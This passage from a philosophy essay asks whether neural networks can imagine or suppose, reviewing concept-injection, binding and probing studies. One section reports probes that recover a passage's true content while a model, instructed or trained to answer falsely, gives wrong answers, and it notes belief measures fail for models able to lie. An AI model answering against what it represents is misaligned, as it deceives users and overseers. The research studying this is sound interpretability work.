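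People also have trouble keeping a thought out of mind on request. When told not to think about a white bear, they think about one more often than if nobody had mentioned it. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, when the trained assistant was told not to think about the bridge, its readouts also included words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. For the same model before its training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these words may be a trace of the model registering its own failure. They have not shown that the failure causes the words, and the instruction alone might prompt them.

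Contents that the prompt doesn't mention are better evidence against priming. The word "seven" doesn't appear in the instruction to evaluate 3² − 2, and it isn't closely associated with those numbers. The model had to work it out while copying the sentence. The model also chose soccer itself, since the prompt asked only for a sport, though it was about to say the word. So some of what a model calls to mind on request isn't just repeated from the prompt. But the clearest case is arithmetic, which people can do without imagining anything. For "aquariums", much of the effect could still be priming that the instruction strengthens or weakens.

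### Was it seen or thought?

Psychologists call distinguishing what one has perceived from what one's own mind has produced "reality monitoring". To test this in a network, researchers need to know which contents did not come from the input. They can ensure this by adding a concept direction directly to the network's activations.

Lindsey told the models that an experimenter might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard models never claimed to notice one. In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept such as bread while a model was reading an unrelated sentence. More often than chance, all the models could name the injected word when asked what they were thinking about and copy the sentence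 exactly when asked to repeat it. So the injected word did not simply replace the text.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on large open models and found that the models can detect that something unusual has happened even when they can't reliably say which concept was injected. In a summary of another study of open models, Macar reports that they detected injections at modest rates with no false alarms, and that models without the further training that turns them into assistants could not do this.

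In these experiments a model's only input is text. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six vision-language models, which can confuse a thought with a picture. Each trial used a plain grey image or an image of some object. The model had to name the main object it saw, say whether anyone had injected a thought, and name the thought. The injection was

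h ← h + α‖h‖v

where v is the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (1, 0), then α = 0.2 changes h to (4, 4). For an injected "thought", they added the direction only where the model was writing its answer, and not to the image or the question.

One model, Gemma-3-27B, did fairly well. With a grey image and α = 0.2 at layer 37 of 62, it reported an injection in 44.7% of trials. In 34.7%, it named the right concept as a thought and did not also claim to see it. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one, and never for random directions of the same size. Injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions. The most important control asked only for the first word that came to mind. The same injections then led the model to give the exact word in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3%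 when the question was about injected thoughts, so they did not simply push the model into saying the word.

None of the other five models clearly passed this last control. One, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported an injection in 61% of trials but gave the exact word in only 3.3%, much as Lederman and Mahowald would expect.

Even in Gemma, the line between seeing and thinking was fragile. The table gives results for a grey image.

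| What Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did | Concept reported only as a thought | Concept reported as seen |
|---|---|---|
| Injected it during the answer | 35% | 23% |
| Same, without telling the model that thoughts are separate from the image | 10% | 65% |
| Same as the first row, but asked about the injection before asking what it saw | 0% | 17% |
| Injected a direction made from pictures where the model processes the image (layer 21) | 0% | 47% |

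The rate in the first row fell from 35% to 3% when an image of some other object was in view. Doubling the strength of the injection raised reports of seeing the concept to 51%. Gemma also made the opposite mistake. Under a reworded prompt, it reported an injected thought for 93% of images of objects when nothing had been injected, usually naming something the picture suggested, such as "temptation" for an apple. Injections also affected ordinary descriptions, with up to 87% of captions mentioning the absent object when the researchers added a visual concept direction to photographs of other things.

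These may not all be mistakes about imagination. Adding a visual direction where the model processes an image is a bit like stimulating someone's visual cortex. If she then said she saw a pizza, we would call it a hallucination, and we wouldn't conclude that she can't tell her daydreams from the world. Injections during the answer are closer to imagining, but the experimenter still supplies the content. A more natural test would be to ask a model to imagine a pizza and then ask what is in the photograph it was given.

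### Did the model mean to say it?

If intention decides whether an image is of Elvis or his impersonator, it would help to know whether a model keeps any record of what it intended. Lindsey asked models for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards whether they had meant to say it, the models usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into Opus 4.1's activations from before the answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread only after the forced answer, did not have this effect. So the model evidently relied partly on its earlier activations to judge what it had meant to say.

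Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not find this in Gemma. They showed it an image, forced its answer to "what is the main object?", and asked whether it had intended that answer. It accepted the correct object 97% of the time and rejected a wrong one 99% of the time. When they injected the wrong object beforehand, at layer 29 or 37 or where the model processes the image, Gemma accepted the wrong answer in at most 1.3% of trials. Most likely, Gemma compared the answer with the image. Lindsey's question had no correct answer to check, so the model's earlier states would have been more useful for judging whether an answer was intended. Gemma may therefore still keep a record of what it intended, but any such record did not determine its judgments here.

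### Imagining one thing while looking at another

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also ran a small experiment without injection, which is closer to ordinary imagining. Gemma looked at an image of one object, such as a laptop, and wrote "This is a photo of a laptop". The researchers either told it to imagine a second object, such as a dog, told it not to think about that object, or didn't mention it. In layers 37 to 61, the activations matched the text-based direction for the second object better under "imagine" than under "do not think about" for 95–99% of the 150 concepts. For an unrelated third object, the figure was 35–59%, with no consistent advantage for either instruction.

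This is better evidence of imagery than Lindsey's experiment. The prompt there contained the word "aquariums", and for a language model that word is arguably input matching the content Lindsey looked for. Gemma read the word "dog" but received no picture of one. The researchers also tested directions made from the activations that pictures of each object produce, and these matched better under "imagine" for 85–93% of concepts in layers 37 to 53. Going by these figures alone, the instruction seems to bring back some of what seeing a dog would produce, which is roughly what Nanay's definition of imagery requires.

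The match may show only that the topic is dogs, because directions made from pictures and directions made from words become increasingly alike in the same layers. At layer 53, the text direction closest to a picture-based one was for the same concept 67% of the time, compared with 4% at layer 13. The match is also no evidence of a pictorial format, because the researchers made each picture-based direction by averaging the activations over all 256 positions in the image, which removes most information about where anything was. Finally, the experiment had no condition that merely mentioned the dog, so priming could explain part of the effect.

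Gurnee and colleagues think the contents they found may be mostly verbal because language models act only by producing words. They predict that models able to generate images could also develop a visual component. Their lens could easily miss such a component, since its output is limited to single tokens in the vocabulary.

These experiments do not show that the models call up propositions either. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that three concepts are active but not how the model combines them. The same three words would fit the thought that a spider has eight legs or that eight spiders have legs.

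## What would a network need in order to represent a proposition?

Knowing which concepts are active in a network doesn't tell us which proposition it is representing. Chalmers points out that if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" also contain the same concepts, but someone who imagines the first is not imagining the second. Attitudinal imagining is an attitude to a proposition, so a network can do it only if its state determines which proposition it is representing.

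To represent a proposition, a network needs at least three things beyond active concepts. First, it has to bind each thing to its role, so that the dog is the biter and the man is the one bitten. Second, the result needs a truth condition, a way the world would have to be for it to be true. Binding alone does not supply one, because the phrase "the dog that bit the man" also makes the dog the biter but is neither true nor false. Third, the combination has to affect later processing in a way that the separate concepts would not. A network that represents the dog as having bitten the man should predict that the man needs a bandage, and if the roles are swapped, it should predict that the dog needs one.

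Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" to describe the search for the propositions that AI systems represent and the systems' attitudes to them. In his view, its long-term aim is a "thought log" that would list a system's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess-playing system's log lists the goal of winning and the judgment, held with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win. Suppositions would be another kind of entry.

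A sparse auto-encoder can provide something like a log of concepts, but Chalmers thinks that every proposition cannot have its own feature. The largest auto-encoder that researchers used on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features. Just 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs can form about 100 million sentences like "the dog bit the man", so a network that can represent most of these propositions has to build them from parts.

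### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks either cannot represent propositions or do so in a way that offers no new theory of the mind. They observed that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. By contrast, a tourist who has memorized a phrase book may know one of these sentences without knowing the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that thoughts are made of symbols, as sentences are made of words. The same symbol for John occurs in both thoughts, and mental processes respond to how the symbols are arranged, so whatever enables a person to think one thought also enables her to think the other.

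The networks of the time had nothing obviously like this. If one unit stands for the whole thought that John loves the girl, a network could have that unit and lack one for the thought that the girl loves John. If separate units stand for John, loving and the girl, the same three are active for both thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without structured representations can't explain systematicity, while one that has them merely implements a system of symbols, much as a chip implements a word processor, so it is the theory of the symbols that explains systematicity.

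They were arguing about networks as a theory of the human mind. But "mere implementation" is no objection to the idea that networks imagine, because a network that implements symbols still represents propositions and could suppose that one of them is true. The idea is threatened only if networks have no structured representations.

### A sentence in four numbers

Paul Smolensky replied with the tensor product, a method for storing structure in a pattern of activations. Each thing (a "filler") and each role has its own list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's list by every number in the role's list. To represent the whole sentence, one adds together the results for all the filler-role pairs.

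Say that the dog is (1, 2), the man is (3, 1), the role of biter is (0.6, 0.8) and the role of bitten is (0.8, −0.6). Then "the dog bit the man" is:

dog as biter: (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)
man as bitten: (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6)
sum: (3, −1, 2, 1)

The same procedure for "the man bit the dog" gives (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4). Simply adding the lists for dog and man would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

The roles are also recoverable. To find out who did the biting, a later layer can multiply each half of the sum by the list for biter and add up the products. For the first sentence, (3, −1) gives 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 and (2, 1) gives 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The answer is (1, 2), the dog. For the second sentence, the same calculation gives (3, 1), the man. (It works exactly because the lists for the two roles are at right angles and have length 1. A fuller version would include the verb.)

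Smolensky thought that this avoided both sides of the dilemma. The same lists and the same operation produce both sentences, so a network that can represent one can represent the other. Yet none of the four numbers stands for the dog or for biting, as a symbol would. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that this lack of symbols is the problem. When (3, −1, 2, 1) is active, the dog's list, (1, 2), is not, so it is not really a part of the representation and can't cause anything. They added that a network could just as well lack the tensor scheme, so systematicity would be an accident.

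The complaint about causes seems weaker now that researchers can intervene on activations. If removing the "dog as biter" component changes who gets the bandage, and removing other components of the same size doesn't, then that component has a causal effect, whether or not we call it a part.

Chalmers made two replies in the early 1990s. First, he said that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument proves too much. If it showed that networks cannot have structured representations, it would apply equally to networks that implement symbol systems, which Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted are possible. Second, he ran an experiment. One network learned to compress sentences into short lists of numbers, and another learned to turn the list for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", directly into the list for its passive counterpart, "Michael is loved by John". The second network also succeeded with sentences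 outside its own training pairs. It never unpacked the sentences into words, so its processing was sensitive to their structure without handling symbols one by one.

### Is there anything to find?

Some philosophers doubt that propositional attitudes exist. Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that "belief" and "desire" are terms from a folk theory of the mind that science may discard. They also argued that brains compute with patterns of activation that have little in common with sentences.

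William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon gave a version of this argument based on two small networks. They trained one to judge 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false, and the other to judge the same sentences plus one more. The two had different weights throughout, and no identifiable part of either network was its belief that dogs have fur. In everyday explanations, one belief can lead to an action while another, equally relevant belief plays no role, but every judgment in these networks depended on nearly all the weights at once. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs.

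If the argument succeeds, it shows that people don't suppose or pretend anything either, at least as philosophers usually describe these attitudes. The argument is also mainly about what a network stores in its weights. An episode of imagining would be in the activations, which may have separable parts even when the weights don't. Chalmers accepts that "belief" and "desire" may need more precise replacements, but he thinks it is hard to explain either people or AI systems without something close to goals and models of the world. He adds that a system can have propositional attitudes without an architecture built out of sentences.

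The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argued in 2023 that it is premature to say that language models lack symbolic structure. The fact that they are neural networks does not rule it out, but good performance is not enough to show that they have it. She thinks the way to find out is to study the representations and procedures behind their behavior.

### Attaching Alice to France

The best-known work of this kind concerns who goes with what. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the language model LLaMA-30b passages that placed one person, say Alice, in the capital of France and another, Bob, in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lived in. The pairing is new in each passage, so the model has to record it in its activations. They proposed that it does so by adding matching labels:

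activations for Alice = vector for Alice + name label 0
activations for France = vector for France + country label 0

Bob and Thailand get label 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples with different names and countries, so that the vectors for particular ones cancelled out. Adding this difference to Alice's activations and subtracting it from Bob's should swap their labels, and the model should then place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original passage.

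| Intervention | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the names' labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging both sets of labels restores the original pairs, and the model's answers followed. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The labels were also fairly general. In passages with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels and replaced them with ones from a different task, about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 when they restored labels from the original task and 0.31 with random vectors. The interventions worked better in larger models. However, in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

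Researchers have since disputed how simple the mechanism is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested what it calls the prevailing view, that a model finds the right item by its place in the sequence of pairs. Experiments on nine models and ten binding tasks showed that this works for pairs near the beginning or end of a passage but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also rely on the other member of the pair and on a more direct pointer to the answer. The models still pair the items, but a researcher who looks for only one kind of label could miss the pairing.

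### Reading propositions out of a passage

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding to decode whole propositions. Each passage described two people and gave each a country, an occupation and a favourite food, for a total of six propositions. Probes identified the names, countries, occupations and foods from the activations of Tulu-2-13b. The researchers then compared these activations within a 50-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space, where items that belong together are similar, and matched each country, occupation and food to the most similar name.

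The probes were built using simple English templates and tested on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. Exact match is the share of passages for which the probes decoded all six propositions and no others. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of propositions that appear in both the decoded and correct lists by the number that appear in either. If five of six decoded propositions are correct, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

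| Passages | Probes: exact match | Probes: Jaccard | Asking the model: exact match | Asking the model: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| English templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Finding the right 50 dimensions was essential. With 50 random dimensions, exact match on the templates fell from 0.97 to zero.

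The last row is the most relevant to imagining. Instructing the model to answer wrongly changed its answers but hardly affected the propositions that the probes decoded. The same was largely true after Feng and colleagues trained the model to give false answers about Spanish passages. The model's answers then scored zero on both measures, while the probes still had a Jaccard index of 0.68. So a model can evidently keep a record of a passage's content while answering as if that content were different. Pretence would also require a content to be separate from what the model does with it.

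But these propositions are unusually easy to bind. Laos can't live in Alice, so once the probes have paired the two, it is clear which has which role. Feng and colleagues leave the binding of things to roles to later work. A pairing also need not be a claim. The pair "square, green" could represent either the statement that the square is green or the phrase "the green square", which is neither true nor false. The similarity between two lists of activations is therefore not evidence that the model treats the pairing as holding in the situation described, though the model's correct answers are some evidence that it does.

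### Who treated whom?

For sentences like "the dog bit the man", the evidence is less clear. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared how four language models represented pairs of sentences. People judge how similar two sentences are partly by who does what to whom, but the overall similarity of the models' representations followed the sentences' grammar instead. The study found little evidence that any subset of hidden units represented who was acting and who was acted on, though some attention heads registered these roles reliably.

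The lens that Gurnee and colleagues developed, described earlier, lists the words a model is ready to output. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the directions the lens reads from also show who does what. For three models, they wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs, such as a doctor and a nurse. They varied who treated whom, which noun came first, and the grammatical construction, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting word order or a passive verb.

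The probe identified the roles correctly 98–99% of the time using all the activations at the end of the sentence. Its accuracy fell to 57–59% using only the 16 most active lens directions, which was no better than using 16 random directions. Guessing would give 50%. Because Smolensky's scheme multiplies fillers by roles, Dawlah and colleagues also tried probes that could multiply activations together, but these did no better on the lens directions.

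So the contents that are easiest to read off a model, including those it can activate on request, may not include the structure that makes a proposition, though other evidence complicates this. In one of the three models, Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active lens directions at the noun lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, with little effect on another kind of question about the same people. Removing random directions had almost no such effect. The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. Attempts to steer the roles by pushing activations in a fitted direction affected binding no more than control directions did, but a separate check on the strength of the editing method failed in all three models, so this result means little.

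The 98–99% also needs a caveat, because it comes from probes trained and tested on the same pair of nouns. Probes trained on two pairs and tested on the third scored 59–64% at the noun itself and 28% at the end of the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the second score, which is far below chance, to their probing setup. If thought is systematic because the same code for "the one who did it" is used for both doctors and drivers, one would expect better transfer. The poor transfer may also explain why Denning and colleagues found so little, since a signal that differs from noun to noun would be hard to detect across varied sentences. The models answered the role questions correctly between 79% and 99% of the time, so they have the information in some usable form.

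### Following a situation as it changes

Supposing usually involves more than one fixed proposition. A child who pretends that a box contains a peach can pretend to move the peach to another box, which leaves the first box empty in the pretense. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas looked for representations of changing situations in the older models BART and T5. In one task, a passage described the contents of some beakers and then what someone did with them. They used a probe on the activations from the words that had introduced a beaker to predict which description of its final contents was true.

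The probes had some success, but *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that testing the models' predictions gave different results from probing. The models were either not capturing the state of the situation or not using it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes using probes on Llama-3.1-70B to look for the contents of several boxes at once. The activations at the last word of the passage did not consistently contain the whole state.

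The model may still be keeping track of the boxes. On Feng and Steinhardt's account, a model leaves each pairing where it occurred in the text and looks it up when a question requires it. A representation of the whole situation might then exist only in pieces, as is arguably true of people, who can follow a long story without having all of it in mind at any moment. A researcher who examined only the latest activations would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the network was not representing the imagined situation.

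### About words or about the world?

Even if a language model binds the dog to the role of biter, a critic can object that its states are about words. The model learned from text, and Langland-Hassan describes all of such a model's factual knowledge as grounded in statistical relationships among words. A state representing how "dog" and "bit" occur together could be true or false, so it would have propositional content. But it would be the wrong content, because imagining that a dog bit a man means imagining something about animals.

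One reply is that the relationships among words reflect the structure of what they describe, and that a network can learn this structure. The Othello network received only lists of moves and came to represent a board. Feng and colleagues' probes, trained on English templates, still recovered many of the propositions in Spanish stories, so the representations they detected were not tied to particular English words. But structure alone does not fully determine what a network represents, just as a map with no names on it could be a map of any island with the right shape.

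Chalmers mentions a further reply, which he credits to Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, that language models may inherit the meanings of the words they use. Most people who have beliefs about Aristotle know of him only through other people's words. Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. The words of a network trained on that community's writing might refer to things in the same way.

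Together, these replies seem to be the best answer to the objection, since inheritance can supply the names that the map lacks. They still depend on the network counting as a user of the words, and a parrot that has learned to say "elm" presumably does not. The network may differ from the parrot in what it can do with the word, such as inferring that an elm has leaves. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers develops a theory in which such inferences matter most for the content of thought, while something like information matters most for perception. The objection is also weaker against models that learn from images as well as text.

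If inheritance is the right answer, activations can't fully determine what a network is imagining. Putnam also described a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Two identical networks, one trained on Earth and one on that planet, would have the same activations but think about different liquids. Chalmers suggests that a description that fits both, such as "the clear liquid around here", is often enough for interpreters.

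### Maps as well as sentences

Chalmers also proposes loosening the requirement for propositional content. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings has no subject or verb, but it can be right or wrong about where things are. He counts states like this as *generalized propositional attitudes*. One can specify their content without a sentence, for example as a spatial layout or as the set of possible worlds that fit the state. Such attitudes don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has them, since it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

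On the attitudinal account, then, a network's ability to suppose something does not depend on whether Fodor or Smolensky is right. Early in processing, a diffusion model forms a layout, such as a large object on the left with a smaller one behind it, that a scene could match or fail to match. A system without language could in principle take an attitude to this content. This fits Van Leeuwen's view that imagery is part of what a person represents and leaves open whether she believes it or pretends it.

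Maps can't replace sentences in every case, though. An ordinary map can place the hut north of the well, but it can't easily show that the hut is either north or south of it, or that if the well is dry then the hut is empty. People often suppose such things. Sets of possible worlds can represent "either" and "if", but they can't distinguish between impossible suppositions. A student who wants to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational starts by supposing that it is rational. That supposition is true in no possible world, and neither is the supposition that 2 + 2 = 5, so the two would have the same content.

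The looser requirement is also very easy to meet. A thermostat set to 70 degrees in a 60-degree room represents a temperature the room does not have, but we wouldn't say it is pretending the room is warm. The 70-degree setting is a goal, so the thermostat represents something that isn't actual without having the attitude needed for imagining.

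## What would make a network's attitude to a proposition non-committal?

People can represent something without believing or imagining it. For example, they may deny that a cup is full, wonder whether it is, want it to be, or copy the words "the cup is full" from a list. Someone who imagines that the cup is full treats it as full in some ways, such as by concluding that tipping it would make a mess, but doesn't add these conclusions to their beliefs about the actual cup.

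### Leslie's tea party

The psychologist Alan Leslie invited children to a pretend tea party with empty cups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the children saw one cup tipped over, they imagined that cup as empty and the others as still full. The table shows what a child should represent in a version with two cups, A and B, if she also pretends that the tea spills onto the tabletop.

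| | Inside the pretence | Outside the pretence |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone tips a cup | A is full, B is full, the table is dry | A is empty, B is empty, the table is dry |
| After someone tips A | A is empty, B is full, the table is wet | A is empty, B is empty, the table is dry |

After the tipping, cup A is empty both in the pretence and in reality, so a researcher who decoded only "A is empty" from a network could not tell which one it was about. Cup B and the table are more informative. The real tipping and the child's knowledge that liquid falls out of upturned cups also have to affect the pretence, while the pretend spill must not affect her beliefs about the real table.

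Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich's *single code hypothesis* says that beliefs and attitudinal imaginings share a representational format, so the same inference processes can work on both. They use it to explain why people reason about pretend tea much as they do about real tea. If the hypothesis is true of a network, its activations for "cup B is full" should be similar in a pretence and in a factual report, and later layers should compute similar inferences from them. A probe trained on factual passages about cups should also work on passages that describe a pretence about cups.

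But a network that believed there was tea in the cup would pass this test too. To count as pretending, a network also needs a feature in its activations that marks which contents belong to the pretence, and its later processing has to depend on that feature.

### Quarantining, action and control

Tamar Szabó Gendler calls the separation between what people imagine and what they believe *quarantining*. Someone who imagines winning the lottery does not expect to find a million dollars in her account. Quarantining sometimes fails, which Gendler calls *contagion*. A person who has imagined a monster in the closet may hesitate to open it, even though she knows it is empty.

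People don't quarantine what they imagine perfectly, so we shouldn't demand that a network do so. If a model that has just written a ghost story gives slightly gloomier answers about an old house, that might be contagion. If it then lists the ghost among the house's occupants, it apparently never separated the story from the facts. There is no agreed amount of leakage that shows a state was a belief all along. Susanna Schellenberg argues that imagination and belief are two ends of a continuum, and that an actor deeply immersed in a role is somewhere in between. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that borderline cases are a poor reason to merge two attitudes that are usually distinct. If Schellenberg is right, we would expect a marker in the network that varies by degrees as a story becomes more absorbing. A sharp switch between two states would fit better with distinct attitudes.

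Imagining also differs from belief in how it affects action. A man who believes that his trousers are on fire will pour water on himself, but a man who only imagines it will not. Pretend play is a harder case, because a child who pretends to drink does lift the cup. Some philosophers think her imagining moves her directly, as a belief would, and others think it does so less directly.

Language models raise the same difficulty, because most of what they do is write. A model writing a story about a spilled cup should write that the table is wet, so we can't require that a pretence have no effect on its output. We can require only that the pretence not affect outputs that concern the actual world. Suppose an assistant with access to a user's calendar writes a story in which the user's Friday meeting is cancelled. The story may describe her free afternoon, but the assistant should not delete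 the real meeting. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider it an open question whether language models have robust dispositions to act at all. If they don't, this difference between imagining and belief will be hard to find in them.

The tea party also shows the difference in voluntary control described earlier. When the game ends, a child can stop treating cup B as full without learning anything new about it, but she should stop believing it is empty only if she gets evidence, such as seeing someone fill it. Likewise, telling a network "let's pretend" or "stop pretending" should be enough to start or end a pretence, but it should not change what the network treats as true of the actual cups.

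### Does training give a network's states an aim?

Some philosophers distinguish imagining from belief by what each is supposed to achieve, rather than by what it does. On this normative account, belief aims at truth and imagining does not. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant. There is nothing wrong with her imagining this when she isn't a chef. If she believed it, her belief would be defective simply because it was false, even if it gave her more confidence in the kitchen.

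Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to predict text has no states that aim at truth, and therefore no beliefs. Its states are supposed to help it assign the right probabilities to the next word. They may represent the world accurately, but if a simpler and less accurate picture of the world predicted the text better, nothing would be wrong with that picture.

Further training can change this. Developers usually train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and if raters reward truthful answers, truth may become part of what the model's states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could happen if the model receives input from a camera, or if its developers choose training text because it is true. They concede that the connection to truth may be looser than belief requires, since raters can reward only what they believe is true.

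Hofweber and colleagues' argument about pre-training is open to question. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. People are partly products of a process that maximizes reproductive success, yet they track the truth about some things. Hofweber and colleagues would presumably answer that tracking the truth as a means differs from aiming at it. But then it is unclear how human beliefs came to aim at truth, since evolution presumably favoured them for their usefulness too.

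Even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that a pre-trained model imagines everything it represents. The thermostat's temperature setting doesn't aim at truth either, yet the thermostat doesn't imagine. A model with no committal attitudes would also have nothing for a non-committal attitude to contrast with. Langland-Hassan makes a related point when he says that a language model doesn't distinguish what is in its memory from what it judges to be the most likely proper response. His reason is that such models store statistical relationships, not texts. But a model that stores no texts could still have different activations for true and fictional statements.

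Training a model on ratings might create the contrast that the normative account requires, between states that have truth as their standard and states that don't. Raters who want true answers to factual questions presumably want good stories when they ask for stories, and they don't mark down a story for being false.

On the normative account, inspecting a network is not enough to tell whether it has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish training text that someone selected for being true from text that merely happens to be true. Two models could therefore have identical weights and activations even though only one has beliefs, and a researcher would have to know their training histories to tell which. Neil Sinhababu denies that a norm of truth is either necessary or sufficient for telling belief from imagining. If he is right, researchers can concentrate on the functional differences.

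### What a supposition should share with a belief

To find out whether a network keeps a supposition separate from its beliefs, researchers must be able to identify the beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like representation in a language model, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. The functional profile above suggests which of these criteria a supposition should meet, although Herrmann and Levinstein did not write them with imagining in mind.

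| Criterion | What it requires of a belief-like representation | Should a supposition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about things the model should know | No |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it | Yes, within one supposed situation |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across different subjects | Probably |
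| Use | The model relies on it, in the way appropriate to belief, when producing output | Only for questions about the supposed situation |

*Accuracy* separates supposing from believing. A researcher could ask a model to suppose each of 100 statements in turn, 50 true and 50 false, all about things it should know. A measure of what the model supposes should be high for all 100, while a measure of what it believes should be high only for the true ones. If the supposition measure were high only for the false ones, it would probably be detecting disbelief.

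*Coherence* on its own can't identify beliefs, because other things satisfy it too. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a representation of which sentences are true in some other possible world. For them this is a difficulty, but it is almost exactly what we would want from a supposition. The researcher just has to avoid mixing situations. Suppose that inside the tea party a model gives "cup B is full" a probability of 0.95 and "cup B is not full" 0.05, and that outside it the figures are 0.02 and 0.98. Each pair adds up to 1, as it should. But someone who took the first figure from inside the game and the last from outside it would get 1.93 and wrongly conclude that the model was incoherent. (Some suppositions are incoherent on purpose, as in the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational.)

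*Uniformity* matters because a marker that appeared only in tea parties would more likely be a sign of tea parties than of pretence. But the requirement may be too strict even for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's work, where the direction separating true from false statements seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities. They also say they include uniformity partly because it makes a representation useful to researchers. A network could mark suppositions about cups differently from suppositions about elections and still be supposing in both cases.

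*Use* is the most informative of the four criteria. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model has to say whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it switches to the newspaper, that is evidence that it was relying on the belief. If the forecast is dry but the user asks the model to suppose that it is raining, the model should recommend an umbrella for the supposed situation but not for the user's actual walk. Removing the supposed rain from its activations should change only the first recommendation.

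A single criterion can be badly misleading. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that identified true statements with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France" to one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe for supposition could fail in the same way by learning to detect the word "suppose".

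Asking the model would be simpler, but its answers wouldn't show whether it believes a proposition or is pretending. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's degree of belief in a proposition as the probability it gives to answers like "yes", divided by the total probability it gives to answers like "yes" and answers like "no". Suppose a model is asked during a pretend tea party whether cup B is full, and it gives "yes" answers a probability of 0.72 and "no" answers 0.08. The measure is then 0.72/0.80, or 0.9, but the model could either believe that there is tea in the cup or be playing along. Hofweber and colleagues say that their measure captures only the beliefs a model reveals and would not work for a model able to lie. It would have the same problem with a model able to pretend.

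### Is imagining a separate attitude?

Langland-Hassan (2020) argues in *Explaining Imagination* that even people don't need a special attitude to imagine a proposition, which challenges the earlier suggestion that a network would need one. He holds that attitudinal imagining consists entirely of more basic states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. He compares theories that only call it "belief-like" to a cake recipe that lists cake as an ingredient.

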